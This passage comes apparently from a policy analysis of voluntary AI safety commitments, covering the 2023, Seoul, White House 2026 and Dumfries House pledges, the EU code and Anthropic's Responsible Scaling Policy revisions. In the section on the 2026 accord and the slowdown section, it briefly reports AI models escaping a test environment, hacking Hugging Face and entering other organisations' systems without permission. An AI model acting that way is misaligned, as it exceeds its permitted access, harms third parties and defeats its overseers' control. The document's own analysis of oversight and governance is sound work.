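A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because apart from the commitment to publish reports, the companies had never promised to document what they did. A company might guard its weights well but not disclose how, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

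The reporting commitment is the exception, because a company breaks it by not publishing the required information. OpenAI had a high total score but lost points for not adequately reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses. Unless the researchers overlooked a document, this is better evidence of a broken promise than the eleven zeros for security.

A high score can be misleading too. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when the company also did something that undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers also used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so each company largely controlled the evidence used to score it.

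Some promises were too vague to judge, such as "advancing privacy", which nobody had defined. Several companies had also promised to guard model weights although they developed few models. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments name a specific goal, fit the kind of company making them, and require a public report within about six months.

These results don't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business already fitted the commitments better. It was similarly hard to tell how much of Sweden's sulphur cuts resulted from its commitment.

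### The Seoul promise to stop

Unlike the White House commitments, the next set obliged companies to hold back a dangerous model. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and most of the leading American developers. By February 2025 four more had joined: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax. Ministers at the summit issued a separate statement.

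Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable unless the risk could be reduced. Each company also promised to check how close its models were to those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below them.

This pledge is conditional, and like DuPont's promise about CFCs, it lets the company decide whether the condition has been met. Unlike DuPont, the Seoul companies promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give examples of intolerable situations. They were also supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but nobody could overrule a company that set its threshold too high.

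Threshold uncertainty helps explain why the companies set their own thresholds. Scientists could not tell governments at what point a model becomes dangerous, so there was no agreed figure to put in the text, and the companies knew their own models best. The drawback is that 20 private thresholds cannot help parties coordinate the way a shared one can. In the laboratory, the known total of 150 chips helped participants coordinate.

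The frameworks that followed sometimes defined the same term differently. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model had "critical" biological capability if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. A model at the lower "high" level could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. In Meta's February 2025 framework, "critical" meant that a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic plan and that Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta said it would stop developing such a model. If both companies had a model just below "critical", an outsider would not know from that alone whether the two models were equally dangerous.

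A company can also move its threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is reasonable for a single company, because holding back alone may protect nobody if the same capability is available elsewhere. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful developer can loosen the standards of all the others. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise to pause from its framework.

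### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, of the Seoul companies and their frameworks. The list had eleven frameworks around the time of the Paris deadline and twelve in December 2025.

| | Around February 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 11 | 12 |
| Published a related document only | 2 | 2 |
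| Published neither | 7 | 6 |

The eleven included one from Elon Musk's xAI that was still a draft. Nvidia supplied the twelfth. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six companies, 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had nothing in METR's December list. So by the end of 2025, 60% of the signatories had done what they promised, including nine of the eleven American companies but none of the three Chinese ones.

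There is some evidence that the pledge affected what companies did, as well as evidence that they complied. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt those three. But six companies (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened. It is unlikely that all six had planned to publish then anyway. The deadline probably led several companies to write and publish rules that they would otherwise have published later or not at all.

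A count of documents does not show whether the companies acted on those rules. METR warns that it does not necessarily endorse the contents of a framework by listing it.

Frameworks published since the end of 2025 are weaker evidence that the Seoul promise worked, because some companies now have a legal reason to write them. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that updates its framework today may be responding to that law or to EU rules rather than to its Seoul promise.

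### Disputes over late and missing reports

Companies normally describe a new model's safety tests in a report called a system card or model card. In 2025, several companies released models without one or published it only after the public had begun using the model.

The dispute most directly related to the Seoul commitments concerned Google. The company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025, published a short model card about three weeks later and gave more detail at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. It had called the March version experimental, so it could argue that the full release came later.

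OpenAI released Deep Research, a research tool, in February 2025, about three weeks before publishing its system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for replacing its draft framework with a final one. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which drew public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it published a model card in August.

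The wording of the promises made these disputes hard to settle. The Seoul companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they did it, but they set no date for publishing the results. They also did not specify whether an experimental version counts as deployed, or who decides that a model is not at the frontier. Chayes and Chayes would see this as ambiguity and recommend clearer wording. Downs and colleagues would probably ask why companies with large legal departments left it unclear.

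A three-week delay in publishing a safety report matters little if the company has finished its tests and found nothing alarming, but much more if it is still testing while millions of people use the model. Outsiders can't tell which is the case until the report appears. Setting a publication date is one of the easiest improvements to make, because it requires neither access to the company nor agreement about where the danger begins.

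### The White House accord of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported that some of the organisations OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed.

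On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" was the administration's new term for AI in general.) The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* sets out:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems "in unintended ways".
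2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and other heavily regulated businesses already use layers like these, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. These layers improve on the 2023 commitments, which involved outsiders in testing models but not in checking how companies ran their safety work.

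The accord assigns no government agency to supervise the companies and sets no technical standard for the audits. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it also does not settle who will choose the auditors. The companies need not publish the results. If each company hires its own auditor, decides what to have audited and keeps the report private, an auditor who criticizes a company risks losing it as a client without the public learning why.

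The auditors also assess only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If a developer's rule is to review one in a thousand of its AI agents' actions, an auditor could confirm that the developer follows the rule, even if it is far too lax to catch a model that is hacking a neighbour's network. The accord's four layers contain no equivalent of the Seoul threshold, so a company could satisfy all of them without ever having to hold back a model.

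At first the accord had no deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on some in December. Companies should have their internal teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and their internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse could not establish what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Neither date has passed, so nobody can yet score the accord as Wang and colleagues scored the promises of 2023.

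It also covers fewer developers than the earlier pledges. Microsoft and Amazon made both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, and the White House meeting included Microsoft representatives and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, but neither company is among the six signatories. No Chinese company took part. Commenting on earlier American calls for a slowdown, Chinese state media said that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware.

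### The Dumfries House Principles

The British effort that followed covered more subjects and was less formal. In September 2026 King Charles III invited leaders of AI companies to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, to see whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, worked on the text with participants over the next few months and published it on 4 December.

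The ten principles are mostly general. AI should serve people and the environment, be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and share its benefits and burdens fairly. Others deal with work, education and caution with frontier AI. A few passages are more specific. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone or to deny a person care or freedom. No person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI.

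The document also lists three things that need absolute limits: biological weapons, AI systems that copy themselves without human control, and attacks on critical systems. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that setting those limits will take an international agreement. The developers therefore left governments to make the firm promises that would matter most.

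It is unclear who has promised what. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Faisal reports that people from those companies and Amazon agreed to the principles, but that the document has no list of signatories. If Faisal is right, the principles are closer to a standard than to a commitment, because an executive does not publicly promise to follow them by attending a palace reception.

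It would also be hard to tell when a company had broken the principles. They require anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards to be held accountable, but they do not specify to whom, or what counts as a safeguard. Their aim, IT-Online (2026) reports, is to describe values and limits against which people can judge later choices; the foundation did not intend them as regulation. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but told IT-Online that engineers still had to put them into practice, including by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

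In his speech at the launch, the King similarly said he hoped the principles would encourage people to "translate principle into practice" (LBC, *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats*).

### Whether such pledges are worth having

These pledges have given companies and governments a common vocabulary. Before 2023 hardly anyone outside a few laboratories used terms such as "safety framework" or "capability threshold". Developers in several countries now organise their policies around these terms, even if they define the levels differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose six members took the top six places in the 2023 scoring, publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep their commitments. Chinese developers have made safety commitments that mirror the Seoul ones, according to a Carnegie Endowment article in METR's list of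 resources.

A shared vocabulary is useful to lawmakers too. They can require what companies already do and know to be feasible, which lowers the cost of a new rule and the resistance to it. California's law mainly requires companies to publish a framework, which the Seoul companies had already promised to do voluntarily. The signatories of the 2026 accord accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Wildeford suggested that courts might also come to treat the practices as part of reasonable care.

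Supporters also think regulators could punish broken pledges under existing law. Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that breaks a public commitment. The FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Breaking a pledge is not illegal in itself, but a company could break the law by telling customers that an independent auditor checks its models when none does.

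The commission has used this power against technology companies before. It accused Facebook of misleading users about privacy and placed the company under a formal order in 2012. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

The Facebook case also shows how slow this route can be. The commission usually obtains only an order for a first deception, and the heavy penalty comes if the company violates that order. In Facebook's case this took seven years. The commission would also have to show that a statement was misleading, which is difficult if the company promised only "robust" controls. Companies that take the threat seriously may make vaguer promises. The commission would also have to be willing to bring the case under a president who told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

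Critics think the pledges do harm by making stronger rules look unnecessary. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). While some members of Congress were proposing mandatory safeguards, House Speaker Mike Johnson was calling for voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. DuPont's promise may have had this effect in the 1970s.

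It is hard to tell how often voluntary pledges prevent regulation. The 2023 commitments were explicitly a stopgap until regulation arrived, and the European Union and California both passed laws after companies had made their pledges. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but opposition to regulation there has many other causes. The pledges may have given opponents a convenient argument without changing any votes.

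Another objection is that careless developers can free ride by staying out, or by signing and doing nothing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on deciding alone what happens. According to Infobae, he said companies warn of existential risks from their own products while governments offer them tax breaks and data centres.

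This objection is stronger for some promises than for others. Publishing a framework takes a few months of staff time and reveals little to competitors, so it can be worth doing even if rivals do not. A company that holds back a finished model could lose its lead, so that promise is the most exposed to free riding. Consistent with this, most of the Seoul companies published their frameworks, and the disputes of 2025 arose when a report would have had to be ready before a competitive release.

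### A voluntary code with law behind it

The European Union has combined a voluntary text with legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

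The Act gives little detail on how a company should do all this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more. Independent experts drafted it with advice from developers, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that declines must show this some other way and can expect more questions from regulators.

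The safety chapter overlaps substantially with the Seoul commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework, defines levels of risk and decides in advance which ones it will accept. If a model's risks are not acceptable, the company must not proceed until they are. Every signatory has to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

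The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific than the earlier pledges on the points disputed in 2025. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's safety by the time they put the model on the market, though they may get a short extension in limited cases. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. They must also generally use outside evaluators, unless they can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe or that they could not find anyone qualified.

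Most leading Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral, though a signatory, was still among the companies that had published no framework under the Seoul commitments at the end of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements, whereas refusing a purely voluntary pledge would have left it with no further obligation.

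The penalty changes the incentives in a way that a promise cannot. In the earlier prisoners' dilemma, racing paid a developer one point more than restraint whatever its rival did. Suppose that a regulator discovers a violation with probability q and imposes a penalty worth f points. Restraint then pays better if

q × f > 1,

even for a developer that expects its rival to race. A penalty of 5 points is enough if the regulator catches more than one violation in five.

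The largest fine under this part of the Act is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. If the company thinks it has a one in four chance of paying that, the expected cost is €750 million, and it might still release a model early if it expected to earn more by doing so. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, which for some developers would be the greater threat.

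The code has not settled where danger begins. Companies still decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, as they did after Seoul, although the AI Office can now challenge them. The full safety reports go to the AI Office and the public may see only summaries, so outsiders will still struggle to tell how far a company's behaviour has changed.

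## Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause, eight months before other companies agreed to something similar in Seoul. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before its models reached the capability levels at which keeping it would have required the most sacrifice.

### What the 2023 policy required

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic needed stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what later models would require.

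Anthropic would pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic itself judged whether the condition had been met, as DuPont did with its promise on CFCs.

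In a post about the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) credits it with several changes. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its engineers built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. The company switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy. This is the company's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy, but a published deadline plausibly made busy teams prioritize the work.

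Anthropic also adjusted the policy when it proved awkward. In the change log on its website, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The next version of the policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three. In May 2025, the month the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of unscreened users.

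### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund at GovAI, a research centre.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
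| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A much higher threshold, with a strong safety argument recommended for the whole industry |
| Reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
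| Plans for better safeguards | Standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept the official who oversees the policy and the channel for staff to report breaches anonymously. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explaining why. It must have an outsider review a risk report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

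By July, Anthropic had made four further, smaller revisions. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so, which does not oblige it to pause. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons. In July it promised the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular staff as before, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

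The threshold for automated research changed twice. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In the July version, Anthropic specifies that a model does not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

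### Whether a lone pause lowers the risk

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

An example with two firms and invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost each firm 100. Its probability is 20% if both race, 18% if one pauses and 5% if both do. A firm that pauses alone loses 10 in business, and its rival gains 6. If both pause, each loses 4. The expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

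| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | −9, −9 | −28, −12 |
| **A races** | −12, −28 | −20, −20 |

If B races, A does worse by pausing (−28) than by racing (−20), because it gives up 10 to reduce the expected damage by only 2. A would therefore lose a lot and do little good by keeping an unconditional promise to pause while B raced. If B pauses, A does better by pausing too (−9) than by racing (−12).

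A conditional pledge can move both firms from −20 to −9. If each promises to pause for as long as the other does, and each can see at once whether the other is pausing, neither risks pausing alone. The pledge could work even if racing alone brought a gain of 15 instead of 6, which would turn the game into a prisoners' dilemma. If one firm tried to race, its rival would immediately race too, and the first firm would end up with −20.

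Doubt about whether the other firm has paused can undo this. Let q be the probability A assigns to B really having paused. With the original numbers, A's expected payoff is −28 + 19q if it pauses and −20 + 8q if it races, so it pauses only if q is above 8/11, or about 73%. If A is 60% sure that B has paused, it races, even though both firms want a joint pause. In the version with the larger prize, A would race at any value of q unless B could detect the breach and respond.

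The firms need less trust to pause if they expect the catastrophe to do more harm. If each firm's loss would be 200 instead of 100, A pauses whenever q is above 27%. Evidence that the harm would be worse could therefore help bring about a joint pause as much as better inspection could.

The example also shows where Anthropic's argument is weaker. A lone pause would benefit even a selfish firm if it cut the risk from 20% to below 10%, which is more likely if the firm is far ahead and its own models are the main source of danger. A firm that cares about everyone else should value a fall of two percentage points much more than a selfish firm would. Anthropic replies that a lone pause might not lower the risk at all, but nobody has measured how much influence or safety research a paused developer would lose.

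Williams and Freund also suggest that a pause could credibly signal serious danger and might push governments and rivals to act. The example leaves this out because B's choice does not depend on what A's pause reveals. They also point out that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic moved in that direction in June 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside tests and government power to block dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported.

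### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's old promise to pause allowed exceptions. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Starting with the policy's second version, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was on track to pass one of its thresholds soon without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make the case for regulation to the US government.

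OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a similar clause, but it applies only once a rival has released a high-risk system. Outsiders can see whether that has happened, so they can partly check OpenAI's excuse. Anthropic's would have been harder to check because it could have rested on a guess about a model still in a competitor's laboratory. But OpenAI also requires that the overall risk not rise meaningfully, and that condition becomes easier to meet as the number of dangerous systems on the market grows, because each additional one makes less difference.

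Version 3.0 works the other way round, as Williams and Freund explain. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to do more in certain circumstances:

- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
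- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The promises to delay are conditional pledges. They cover a developer far in the lead, which has the most reason to pause alone in the two-firm example. But they apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research.

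The reversal matters most when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing. The old policy kept the strict safeguards in place unless the company had grounds to relax them, whereas the new one leaves the weaker safeguards in place and requires a delay only if the company has strong evidence. Evidence about all competitors is hard to get. If Anthropic had five competitors and were independently 90% sure about each, it would be only 59% sure about all five (0.9⁵).

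*Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, uses a different trigger. Developers would pause together when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, so they would not first have to judge each other's safety work, though they would still have to agree on the tests.

### Safeguards beyond one company

Anthropic's second argument was that it could not build some of the later safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which concluded that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply, but it said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

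This is a good reason not to promise the safeguards by a certain date, but not to drop the promise to pause, which Anthropic made for the case in which safeguards were not ready. It justifies going ahead only when combined with the claim that a lone pause would do little good.

The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under version 3.0 it can report a high risk without having to stop. This makes it easier for Anthropic to be candid, but it also means that such a report need not lead to any change. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must explain this, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

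### Tests that could not settle the question

When Anthropic wrote the policy, it expected that a model would visibly cross a threshold and that the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, however, the evidence was unclear. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, because a model can know the answers without being able to guide someone through making a weapon.

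Another invented example shows how a test can provide very little information once models start passing it. Suppose a dangerous model passes a quick test 95% of the time and a harmless but knowledgeable one passes 80% of the time. An evaluator who initially puts the chance of danger at 30% should lower it to about 10% if the model fails, but raise it only to 34% if the model passes.

Anthropic therefore supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The trial's results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A pause would have solved the timing problem, since a slow study can catch up only if no newer models are released.

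This is an example of threshold uncertainty, though players in the chip game knew how many chips were in the pot but not where the threshold was, whereas Anthropic had defined a threshold but could not tell whether its models had passed it. In both cases, nobody could show that the next step would cross the threshold, so it was hard to persuade others to make a large sacrifice.

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were necessary, and found the burden reasonable. Equal caution at a higher safety level might have required a long pause on equally ambiguous evidence. This uncertainty made the promise harder to keep and weakened the case Anthropic could make to other developers, but it did not show that pausing would be a mistake.

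### Whether it was ever a commitment

Critics argue that a promise was never a commitment if the company drops it when it becomes hard to keep, and the timing supports them. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed both the threshold and the requirement in version 3.0, although by then it had voluntarily provided a report on the risk that its newest model would sabotage the company's work.

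Williams and Freund add that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The critic Nathan Calvin cites the change and Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals as reasons to doubt what the company stands for, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi's account of a public exchange in October.

Defenders reply that such policies were always meant to change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared early if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company releases to find its faults. Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, argued that waiting for rigorous rules could take decades. Defenders can also point to the clause about rivals, which made the old promise conditional from the start.

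The first reply is a better reason for changing tests and thresholds than for removing the consequence of crossing them. Anthropic weakens the second by stating that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". It had not invoked its exception, but rewrote the policy in case it would later need to do so.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they think it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise that nobody would honour. Their main worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

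Amodei answered Calvin by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, Amodei said the company had held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Most of that delay came after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic could therefore show this kind of restraint without the promise, though a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

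The old policy was a voluntary commitment, and it seems to have had an effect where Anthropic could adopt the safeguards without great sacrifice. It is unknown whether the policy could have made the company give up its position in the race, because Anthropic withdrew it before that was tested. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern from a promise without enforcement.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

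Five months after the revision, on 28 July, employees across the industry published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance beyond people's ability to control it, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

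The letter's signatories wanted the means for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to pause now, as Nolan (2026) made clear in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it but wanted the laboratories to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

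A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause was a response to a visible accident, and no published threshold had required it.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the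 rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever others did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) stresses that the company did not promise to slow down alone. Agreeing on limits with competitors would need an exemption from US antitrust law, and Amodei described a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself as barely possible. The order of the steps makes sense in the two-firm example, because evaluators who can see whether a company has slowed raise q, and a conditional pledge is worth little without them.

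Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body, according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about the danger Amodei had stressed most, AI that speeds up AI research inside the laboratories.

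The plan needed the cooperation of the United States and China, but both governments were hostile to it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason to be suspicious. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) notes that Amodei also wanted to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, so Beijing could read the plan as either an offer to cooperate or an attempt to keep China behind.

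In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation, proposing that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a better one. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

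The six-week delay did not depend on what rivals did, so Anthropic can slow down alone when the sacrifice is small enough. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows the original date and only Anthropic will know the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus for investors, and because a false prospectus carries legal risk, the blog accepts that the company did postpone something. The blog is more sceptical of another new rule, under which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a frontier model for research on making models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

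Evaluators could check both claims if they had the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have given evaluators some access, but not to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

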